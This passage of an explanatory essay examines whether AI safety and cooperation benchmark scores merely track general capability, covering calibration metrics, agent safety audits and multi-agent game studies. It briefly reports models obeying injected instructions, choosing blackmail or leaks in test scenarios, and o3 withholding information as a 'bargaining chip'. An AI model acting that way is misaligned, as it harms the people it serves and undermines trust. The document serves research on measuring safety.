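The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. When they replaced the Brier score with the square root of the calibration error alone, using the same models and questions, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

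The Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on one model if the model's accuracy stays fixed. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep accuracy fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because they will be under pressure to raise the score by any available means. They recommend metrics that control for capability by design.

A cooperation score can have the same fault. Suppose a benchmark reports the total income a group of agents earns from a shared fishery. That income depends on whether the agents hold back from overfishing, but also on whether they understand the rules and can calculate a sustainable catch. A more capable group could earn more without being more willing to hold back. If the designers told every agent the sustainable catch and measured how often each one stayed within its share, the score would depend much less on arithmetic.

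### What follows from a high correlation

Ren and colleagues argue that a high correlation means a safety problem will probably shrink without special effort. They draw on Rich Sutton's observation, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that AI methods able to exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on clever design. If scores on a good safety test rise with capability, and capability keeps rising, researchers may do more good by working on problems that bigger models won't fix.

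This is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but a correlation alone isn't enough. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. If five models answer 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14% of the questions safely, in order of capability, the correlation is perfect even though they all still answer most questions unsafely. A funder would also want to know how fast the scores rise and whether they will reach an acceptable level before people rely on the models for something important. Improvement on one property doesn't make a model safer overall either, since the more truthful models also knew more about weapons.

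A high correlation doesn't show that work on the property would raise general capability, because two abilities can improve together for separate reasons. For example, a developer with a large budget might improve its model's mathematics and negotiation through separate work, and both scores would rise even if neither kind of work helped the other.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark results. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising any score requires raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. A project that made models better at cooperation would have a large externality in the deep world and might have none in the contingent one.

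The truth is probably somewhere in between, and Epoch AI found a little evidence that the correlation is partly contingent. Besides the general component, its data contained a weaker pattern in which some models were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently did not extend fully to mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, so this evidence is weak.

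More direct evidence comes from changing a model's behaviour without changing the model itself. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) instructed five models to adopt a personality, for example by describing them as extremely messy, irresponsible and careless. They then ran MMLU and several safety benchmarks, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1's scores changed on both MMLU and the safety benchmarks. In some other models, MMLU scores hardly moved but safety scores did, even on benchmarks that usually track capability closely. The researchers, two of whom (Stephen Fitz and Steven Basart) also worked on the 2024 study, argue against that study's advice to give such benchmarks lower priority.

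The experiment shows that a score can be highly correlated with capability across models and still change independently of capability within one model. It is weaker evidence that safety research could raise such a score without raising capability. One of its main findings was that careless personalities lower safety scores, and it is easier to make a model perform badly than well.

A low correlation doesn't show that a project has no capabilities externalities either, because the correlation describes only the property, and the externalities depend on the method the project uses to change it.

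### History, spread and noise

The correlation also reflects how developers built the models in the sample. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training. A safety score could therefore rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing to it.

Base models offer a partial check because they have not had the later training. TruthfulQA's correlation with general capability was 69.7% among base models and 81.2% among chat models, and sycophancy's was almost the same in both groups, at −65.6% and −66.8%. Safety training therefore can't explain most of either correlation, but it may well explain other results. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and only −31.4% among chat models, as one would expect if developers had trained their chat models to refuse harmful requests.

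Future safety work could change a correlation more drastically. If developers removed knowledge of biological weapons from their strongest models but not from weak ones, the WMDP correlation could switch from strongly negative to positive, although capability would be no safer in itself. Someone could also produce a convenient result by choosing which models to include. It is therefore best to treat the correlation as a description of a particular set of models, compare models built in similar ways, and measure again as methods change. Ren and colleagues recommend regular reassessment for this reason, and they had already seen drift. ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool the best models of 2019, may once have measured something distinct from general capability, but by 2024 its correlation with general capability was 81.5%.

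Rank correlation also says nothing about the size of the differences. Ren and colleagues therefore consider the slope, which is how much a safety score rises for each extra point of capability. A benchmark is most useful for safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high, because a developer then gets an impressive improvement from a more capable model. For an ordinary linear correlation $r$, the slope is

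$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{\text{spread of safety scores}}{\text{spread of capabilities scores}}$$

so once we know the correlation, the slope adds only how widely the safety scores vary. It would be simpler to report that spread directly. It makes a difference to MACHIAVELLI, where scores changed little from one model to another. The −49.9% therefore describes the order of models that behaved rather similarly, and it is less alarming than it looks.

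A benchmark can have a low correlation with general capability and still be a poor benchmark, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models by tossing a coin, for example, would have a correlation near zero. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found faults that no correlation would reveal. About 81% covered only risks that researchers already knew about, 79% relied on simple pass rates that ignored how serious a failure was, and 68% used isolated single-turn exchanges. They also note that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

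Random error in a score pulls its correlation with anything else towards zero. If a test has a reliability of 0.70, where 1 would mean no random error, a true correlation of 0.90 with capability will appear as about 0.75 even if capability is measured perfectly. This is a particular problem for cooperation tests, because the result of a negotiation depends on the partner, the opening offer and chance. A researcher who runs only a few games per model may therefore report a reassuringly low correlation that is due to the small number of games.

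### An audit of agent benchmarks in 2026

The 2024 study mostly tested models that answered questions, whereas cooperation research is increasingly about agents that take actions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues applied similar methods to agents, rerunning four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main results concern the other three benchmarks. To measure general capability, the researchers averaged normalised results on MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA.

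They went further than Ren and colleagues by using partial correlation to test whether a safety score predicts anything once capability is taken into account. They ranked the models by safety score, by an outside result and by capability. They then used the capability ranks to predict each of the other two sets of ranks, and correlated the errors in the two predictions. A positive partial correlation means that models that are safer than their capability would suggest also tend to do better than expected on the outside result.

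The three outside results were success in multi-step retail service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. The top row of the table gives the plain correlation with capability, and the other rows give partial correlations. The R-Judge row uses specificity, the proportion of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless.

| Score | Service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
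|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (specificity) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the partial correlation of 0.72 is clearly distinguishable from chance. It shows that AgentHarm measures something that MMLU and GPQA miss, but not that it measures safety in general, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both count how often a model complies with harmful requests. The other partial correlations are inconclusive. With about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

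The choice of metric mattered as much here as it did for calibration. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the models, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. On the same model answers, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, and specificity had a correlation of 0.16.

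AgentHarm has the opposite weakness, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but was one of the least capable, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. A collusion test that counted only successful attempts would have the same problem, since agents without the skill to collude would look trustworthy.

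Wang and colleagues report that a small sample nearly misled them. Across their first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models good at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. Chance could easily produce errors this large in any comparison of a cooperation test with capability across seven or eight models.

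Correlations were unstable even in larger groups of models. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail was −0.44 among 21 models, and −0.16 after newer models brought the total to 40. The difference could reflect a real change between model generations or just chance, since its uncertainty interval includes zero.

The adjustment for capability is also incomplete. MMLU and GPQA mainly test knowledge, and Wang and colleagues note that they don't measure planning or tool use. This is a serious gap for a cooperation benchmark. Two models could know the same amount of science, but one might reach more agreements because it plans much better. In a partial correlation based on MMLU and GPQA, that difference would look like a difference in cooperation. A fairer adjustment would include a planning test that doesn't involve a partner.

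The audit does provide good evidence that capability alone doesn't determine how a model behaves, so developers' choices could still matter. Three models with similar capability results behaved very differently in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided both in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Wang and colleagues caution that their capability measure may miss relevant differences between the models, and that they can't say what caused the gap.

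## Do cooperation scores track general capability in current models?

Studies from 2026 that tested language models working in teams report correlations between cooperation and general capability ranging from 0.16 to 0.92. Small samples explain part of the gap, but the tests also measure different things. A model may score badly because it doesn't know how to help or because it isn't inclined to.

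### Eight models with nothing to lose by sharing

The 0.16 comes from the twenty-round game in which Yadav and colleagues had ten copies of one model share information for free. An agent playing perfectly asks every agent that holds a piece it needs, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it can. Each agent moves once a round, so a task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit. Ten agents working on two tasks each at a time should therefore finish about 200 tasks over twenty rounds, and a simple program that played this way averaged 204.

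The researchers ran eight models five times each. They also ran versions in which software took over either the requests or the replies. The table gives each group's output as a share of perfect play.

| Model | Playing unaided | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
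| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini, but it finished only a third as many tasks. Across all eight models, unaided output had a Pearson correlation of 0.16 with general capability (p = 0.71). If the two were unrelated, 71% of samples of this size would show a correlation at least this far from zero. The rank correlation was 0.08.

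It is tempting to conclude that capability and cooperation are unrelated, but eight models can't show that. The usual way to find the uncertainty is to transform the correlation $r$ so that its errors are roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $r = 0.16$ and $n = 8$, $z$ is 0.16 and its standard error is 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and transforming back gives a 95% interval for $r$ from −0.61 to 0.78. The data are therefore compatible with more capable models being either much less or much more cooperative. The interval also includes 0.675, the average correlation Ren and colleagues found among ordinary capability benchmarks.

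The same formula shows how many models a better study would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 at the 5% significance level, where $z$ is 0.424, researchers need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.424}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 47$$

models. With only eight, they would have that chance only if the true correlation were about 0.85 or higher. Even these figures are optimistic because they assume independent models, and four of the eight came from OpenAI.

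Yadav and colleagues measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Voters reward correct reasoning, but they may also reward a pleasant tone or neat formatting, so a rating based on exams or programming tasks could rank the eight models differently.

### Asking well and answering willingly

The automated versions are more informative than the overall correlation. Low output when software answers the requests suggests a lack of competence, while low output when software makes the requests suggests a lack of cooperation.

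Models that rank higher on one of the two results tend to rank lower on the other. GPT-5-mini ranks first of the eight when software answers and sixth when software asks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks seventh and third, respectively. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.48. With only eight models, this could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23), but it shows how an overall score might mislead.

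A near-zero correlation between capability and a group's total output can hide a tendency that matters to a funder. Suppose that a group's output is the product of how well its members ask and how readily they answer. A weak model that scores 40% for asking and 90% for answering would produce 36% of perfect output. A middling model with 60% for each would also produce 36%, as would a strong model with 90% for asking and 40% for answering. Capability would be unrelated to total output, even though the more capable models were better at asking and worse at answering.

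The separation is imperfect, though. Automating the requests should help a willing group, because no request is forgotten. Yet o3-mini's output fell from 50.4% to 17.2%, and GPT-5-mini's fell by half. The software sent a request to every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and the volume of requests may have changed how the models behaved. Without the software, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests truthfully and submitted 95.4% of the tasks it was able to complete. With it, those figures fell to 76.5% and 60.7%, and failing to submit a completed task is not a refusal to help others.

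The same problem affects the result for o3. When software did the asking, o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which it held all the information. Simple division suggests that submitting the rest would have raised its output from 15.2% to about 36% of perfect play. Most of the shortfall would remain, so o3 does seem to have been a poor sharer, though not as poor as its original score implies.

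Lapses in sharing also compound when a task depends on several requests. Playing unaided, o3 answered about 60% of requests truthfully. If a task needs four pieces of information from other agents and each request has a 60% chance of success, all four will arrive at the first attempt only 13% of the time.

Yadav and colleagues looked for motives in the private notes that agents wrote before acting. They searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. These phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The figure for o3-mini was only 0.1%, yet it averaged just 27 tasks in the runs that supplied its notes. Its poor results may have been due more to difficulty keeping up than to hard bargaining.

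The published instructions may have encouraged some caution because they omitted the fact that a sender keeps a copy of what it sends. Agents could have worked this out, because the information stayed on their own lists. Still, o3 proposed in one of its notes to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could "retain what I need", which suggests that it had misunderstood the rules.

Tasks were worth $10,000 each, and adding a $1,000 bonus for every piece truthfully sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5-mini gained more from explicit instructions (99%) than from the bonus (75%), although the automated versions had suggested that unwillingness was its main problem. The instructions told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once, so they could have helped either a confused model or a reluctant one.

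### A larger study, with different opponents

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally, so each player gains by letting the others pay.

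Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In games that mainly test skill, the models' scores were much closer together, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordinating with a partner who also wanted to coordinate and from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic reasoning. This suggests that current models differ much more in how often they cooperate than in how well they understand the game.

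Affonso concludes that cooperative dispositions can't be inferred from capability benchmarks, but the paper doesn't report a correlation between the two, so its evidence is indirect. The company that built a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. OpenAI's smallest models became less cooperative over time, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain both trends.

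Neither trend holds for every model. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%). Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones cooperated more. The two small Haiku models scored about 40%, and the four larger models scored about 70%. A moderate positive correlation between capability and cooperation across all 25 models is quite possible.

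But Affonso's comparison between small and large models is not entirely fair, because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another and against scripted opponents, with five trials of each pairing. The nine more expensive models played only against scripted opponents, once each. Most models return cooperation and punish defection, so their cooperation scores depend partly on their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 68.5% of the time. After a defection, each cooperated only about 5% of the time.

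Opus's opponents had just cooperated before 72% of its decisions, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, its cooperation rate in these rounds would have risen from 37% to about 51%, closing nearly half the gap between the two models. This adjustment may be too large, since some opponents cooperate only because the model did. Still, it suggests that a model's cooperation rate depends partly on how its opponents behave.

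Two models can also have similar cooperation rates for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of games in round nine but in none in round ten, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. GPT-4.1's cooperation also fell sharply in the final round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. Defecting at the end takes some strategic understanding, so better reasoning could lower a model's cooperation score. Affonso notes that the data can't show whether the Claude models valued cooperation for its own sake or just failed to consider that their opponents couldn't retaliate after the last round.

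### The same game with bigger numbers

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's cooperation score depends on the units in which the payoffs are written. It would not if cooperation were a fixed trait. Each of five models played 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The researchers multiplied all the standard penalties (0, 2, 6 and 10) by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000, which leaves the game strategically unchanged, much as switching from pounds to pence would.

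The models' behaviour changed substantially, often in opposite directions. A change in scale could therefore reorder the models and alter the correlation with capability, without any change in the models or the incentives. The prompts also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told they were cooperative. It is hard to infer a stable disposition from these results.

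More reassuringly, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma was robust to changes in payoff values. Its agents were told how similar they were to their partner, which may have given them a steadier basis for their choice. Payoff values evidently matter in some set-ups but not others, so their effect is worth checking in each new test.

The length of the history a model sees can matter just as much. In one set of results from *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma with a history length of one, and 25.3% of the time with a history length of 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time at both lengths. A researcher who tested only the shorter history would have judged the three models almost equally cooperative.

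### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Some models reason at length before they answer, which usually makes them better at mathematics and planning. Two studies suggested that it also makes them less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in economic games and did less to enforce norms, and that groups with more of them gained less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public goods games in which players could pay to punish free-riders. The reasoning models tended not to pay and to contribute less themselves, and they earned less as a result.

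Later comparisons mostly did not find a general effect of reasoning on cooperation. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games, including public goods games and games with a shared resource. It scored behaviour from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome when everyone acts selfishly. Reasoning versions scored an estimated 0.02 closer to the selfish end, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Affonso's three pairs of models show no consistent pattern either. Reasoning lowered cooperation from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated more than its ordinary one (36.6% against 31.0%).

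*CoopEval* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the change. Recent models consistently defected in dilemmas that they played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. If models now defect even without reasoning, reasoning can't lower their scores much further. The same models cooperated far more when they could sign contracts with conditional payments or delegate their decision to a mediator. Their defection may therefore reflect an understanding of the incentives rather than a general unwillingness to cooperate, and a benchmark of one-off dilemmas can't distinguish between the two.

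Kumar and colleagues come closest to the sample size that Yadav and colleagues needed, and they found that larger models cooperated more. The effect was small, as a model with ten times as many parameters was only about 0.06 closer to the best group outcome. The choice of game mattered far more, with scores differing by about half the scale between the easiest game and the hardest. Scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, had no clear relationship with cooperation after adjusting for model size and family. Because both help determine a model's mathematical ability, this result doesn't show that the unadjusted correlation is zero.

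### A teamwork benchmark that follows capability

The 0.92 comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has 240 tasks, and each model attempts every task in up to three versions. The model works first alone with all the facts, then on a team with a well-behaved scripted teammate, and finally on a team where that teammate causes trouble, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or going quiet while holding a crucial fact. A model's score includes only the tasks it can solve alone, so it should reflect teamwork rather than ability at the task.

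The scores still followed capability closely. Across 17 models released between August 2025 and October 2026, they had a correlation of 0.92 with an index that combines tests of agentic work, coding, science and general knowledge. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.89, or 0.84 without the two weakest models. The correlation with ratings based on people's votes, the kind that Yadav and colleagues used, was only 0.76.

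Among the six most capable models, teamwork scores tended to fall as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.66. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the strong overall correlation doesn't help much in choosing among the most capable models. For example, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were within a point of each other on the capability index but 11 points apart in teamwork.

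Counting only the tasks that a model could solve alone did not remove all the effects of capability. One group of tests measured initiative, such as placing an absent colleague's order before a price rise. Wu and colleagues looked more closely at six models and found that in 88 of 91 failures, the model had never noticed the problem. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. The failures mostly came from not reading enough of the shared workspace, rather than from indifference. Three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy ones. Keeping track of a crowded workspace is a general skill that agents also need when they work alone.

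Conflict was the only one of the benchmark's eight areas in which more capable models did worse. In these tests, a model and a teammate divided supplies such as food and firewood, which each side valued differently. The goal was to find the division with the highest total value. Leading models found it every time when they worked alone and 84% of the time with a calm teammate. When the teammate applied pressure and threatened to leave, they reached it in only 14% of runs and usually accepted the teammate's weaker offer instead.

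Across 17 models, the correlation between the conflict score and capability was −0.34, with a 95% interval from about −0.71 to 0.17, so the negative relationship is uncertain. It also depends on the scoring, which gave a model a full point for the best deal, half a point for holding firm without reaching it, and nothing for giving in. Yet the deals models accepted after giving in had 93% of the best possible value on average, slightly more than the deals reached by holding firm.

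If we rank the models by the total value of their deals instead, the correlation with capability is about 0.6, whether we leave out negotiations that ended without a deal or count them as zero. The more capable models yielded more often and also left the two sides better off. Wu and colleagues had to judge which of these counts as better cooperation, and they chose to reward firmness because they wanted to know whether a model gives in to a pushy teammate.

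### Which measures reflect skill and which reflect propensity?

Scores in games about shared resources can easily mix skill with propensity to cooperate. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, agents fish from the same lake and lose everything if they take too much. Most groups of models failed. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), this was mainly because they couldn't reason about the long-term consequences of their catch. That is a lack of skill, so we expect more capable models to do better.

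A later version of the game separates cooperation from general capability more clearly. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents proposed laws for their fishery as computer code, voted on them and then lived under the ones that passed. Self-government helped them survive when fish were plentiful, but not when there were too few to support everyone. In those conditions, agents were able to write laws that would have saved the group, but voted them down. However, some of these laws removed members from the group, so voting against them was not necessarily uncooperative. Extended reasoning partly reduced the failures under scarcity.

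A model can also get a good result with little skill. One that always contributes half its money will look sensible in a game where half is the right amount. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests for this by varying the risk of a collective loss, checking whether models choose actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the other players do, and comparing each choice with the best reply to fixed partners. A model that cooperates at the same rate under every condition has a habit of cooperating that may not suit the next situation.

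The table sorts the main measures by what they seem to reflect. The classification is approximate, since no measure is pure.

| Measure | Mostly reflects | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Output when software answers requests (Yadav and colleagues) | Skill | Whether the model bothers to ask everyone |
| Output when software makes requests (Yadav and colleagues) | Propensity | Coping with many requests, submitting tasks |
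| Coordination and strategic reasoning (Affonso) | Skill | The partner's choices |
| Cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma (Affonso; Han and colleagues) | Propensity | Opponents, payoff size, language |
| Closeness to the best group outcome (Kumar and colleagues) | Both | The game |
| Taking the initiative (Wu and colleagues) | Skill | How busy the workspace is |
| Holding out against a pushy partner (Wu and colleagues) | Propensity | How the designers score compromise |
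| Survival of a shared fishery | Both | Scarcity, the rules available |

Cooperation scores most clearly track capability on tests that depend on noticing, planning or keeping track of information. The evidence for propensities is mixed, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. To show that its cooperation score is independent of capability, a project team would need to test about fifty models at several payoff scales, which few teams have the resources to do. It would take less work to test one model in matched versions of the same task, as Wu and colleagues did with their negotiations. The drop from 84% with a calm partner to 14% with a pushy one can't be due to general capability, because the models were the same in both versions.

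## Does the project itself raise general capability?

Comparing a model with itself is also the most direct way to measure a project's side effects. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that researchers measure how much their method changes a model's safety score and how much it changes scores that usually rise with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If safety improves and the other scores hardly change, the result looks like model B rather than model C.

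Their original illustration plots the ImageNet accuracy of image classifiers against how well they detect anomalies. They suggest measuring detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image, so random guessing scores 50%. Among ordinary classifiers, detection rises with accuracy. A method that only raises accuracy moves a classifier along this trend, leaving it no safer than others of the same accuracy. A method that improves only detection moves the classifier above the trend.

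A method can improve a classifier's detection by more than the trend predicts and still make the classifier more capable. Suppose each extra point of accuracy normally comes with half a point of detection, and a new method adds four points of accuracy and five of detection. The trend accounts for two of the five points of detection, and the other three are differential progress. But the four-point gain in accuracy counts against the method under the stricter advice to avoid externalities altogether.

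Cooperation researchers have no trend line this dependable, because the correlation between cooperation and capability varies so much from test to test. They can still directly measure how much a project changes each one.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose a team wants to train a language model to keep its agreements. The team needs three copies of the same base model. It gives the first the cooperation training and trains the second, the control, on other data with the same method and for the same length of time. It leaves the third unchanged.

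The control matters because almost any further training can change both scores. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, shifts cooperation by itself. Comparing the cooperation-trained copy with the untouched one gives the total change in capability, and comparing it with the control shows how much of that change comes from the cooperation data. If both trained copies gain three points in mathematics, the cause is probably something they share, such as practice at writing out long answers, and a developer could have got the same gain from other training.

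The team should measure cooperation in games and with partners that were not part of the training. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) found that training for too long led to formulaic messages and rigid habits, which lowered performance in held-out games. Training against a single opponent can also lower performance in held-out games. In *MARSHAL*, one agent learned noughts and crosses against a fixed expert and another learned by playing itself. The agent trained against the expert scored higher at noughts and crosses when it moved first (88.0 against 75.3), but lower at a cooperative card game that neither agent had practised (12.2 against 29.8).

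The capability tests need to be broad, since a side effect may appear in only one area. A reasonable set would cover mathematics, science, programming, following instructions, keeping track of long documents, and planning without a partner. It should also include ordinary tasks for a team of copies, to catch gains that appear only in groups. All copies need the same prompts and the same limit on answer length, because otherwise a higher score may only reflect more space for reasoning.

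Each copy needs more than one training run because results can vary with the random seed. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a model to cooperate without letting others exploit it. They repeated the training with eight random seeds, and two runs ended in greedy play. The language of the failed runs also drifted, and they often broke the required answer format. These changes could easily have lowered their scores on general benchmarks, but the study did not include any. A run in its most demanding game took about 48 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre chip, so eight runs and eight matching controls would take about 770 chip-hours, which a university group could manage for a small model.

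Finally, the team should decide before training how large a capability gain would matter. If it waits for the results, it can call almost any gain small. With a margin of two percentage points, for example, the team can report "no meaningful gain" only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain lies below two points. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because a short test will miss most real gains.

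The length of test required depends on how many answers change. Suppose two models take the same $n$ questions, and a fraction $f$ of the questions are ones that only one of the models gets right. If their total scores are about equal, the 95% interval extends on either side by roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

When $f$ is 16%, an interval of plus or minus two percentage points requires about 1,500 questions. The interval covers only the random choice of test questions, so differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

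### Comparing two projects

Suppose two projects have gone through this test. Project 1 raises cooperation by 0.60 standard deviations and general capability by 0.05. Project 2 raises them by 0.90 and 0.40. A standard deviation here is the spread of scores across a fixed group of reference models, which makes gains in cooperation and general capability roughly comparable.

The obvious summary is to divide the cooperation gain by the capability gain. This gives 12 for project 1 and 2.25 for project 2. Because it uses changes in scores, it doesn't depend on where each scale starts, as the safety-capabilities ratio of a single model does. But it has a new problem, which is that the capability gain of a good project is close to zero. This is what happens to project 1's ratio if its measured capability gain changes slightly:

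| Capability gain | Cooperation gain divided by capability gain |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 60 |
| 0 | undefined |
| −0.05 | −12 |

An error of 0.05 in the capability figure could turn 12 into 6 or make the ratio undefined, depending on its direction. The strangest result is in the last row, where a project that improves cooperation and slightly reduces capability gets a negative ratio, apparently the worst of all. The ratio also ignores the size of the gains, so a project that gained 0.012 in cooperation and 0.001 in capability would also score 12 despite achieving almost nothing.

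A weighted difference avoids these problems. Let $\Delta S$ be the gain in cooperation and $\Delta C$ the gain in capability, and let $w$ be the number of units of cooperation that a funder would give up to avoid one unit of extra capability:

$$\text{net value} = \Delta S - w\,\Delta C$$

Project 1 is worth $0.60 - 0.05w$ and project 2 is worth $0.90 - 0.40w$. They are worth the same when $0.30 = 0.35w$, that is, when $w$ is about 0.86.

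| Weight on capability | Project 1 | Project 2 | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.700 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1 |

The ranking therefore depends on the weight, which can't be measured. Someone who thinks extra capability does no net harm will set it at zero or below, while someone who expects faster progress to be disastrous might set it at 5. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, but it narrows it by showing that funders who choose weights of 1 and 5 will both prefer project 1.

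The crossover point of 0.86 is uncertain. If project 2's true capability gain were 0.30, the point would move to 1.2, and if it were 0.50, to 0.67. The point also depends on the reference models. If their capabilities were half as spread out, the same raw gains would count as 0.10 and 0.80, and the crossover would fall to 0.43. A team should therefore report both gains with their intervals and name the reference models, so that funders can apply their own weights. No weight is necessary when one project improves cooperation more and raises capability less, because everyone who sees extra capability as a drawback will prefer that project.

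### What training studies have found

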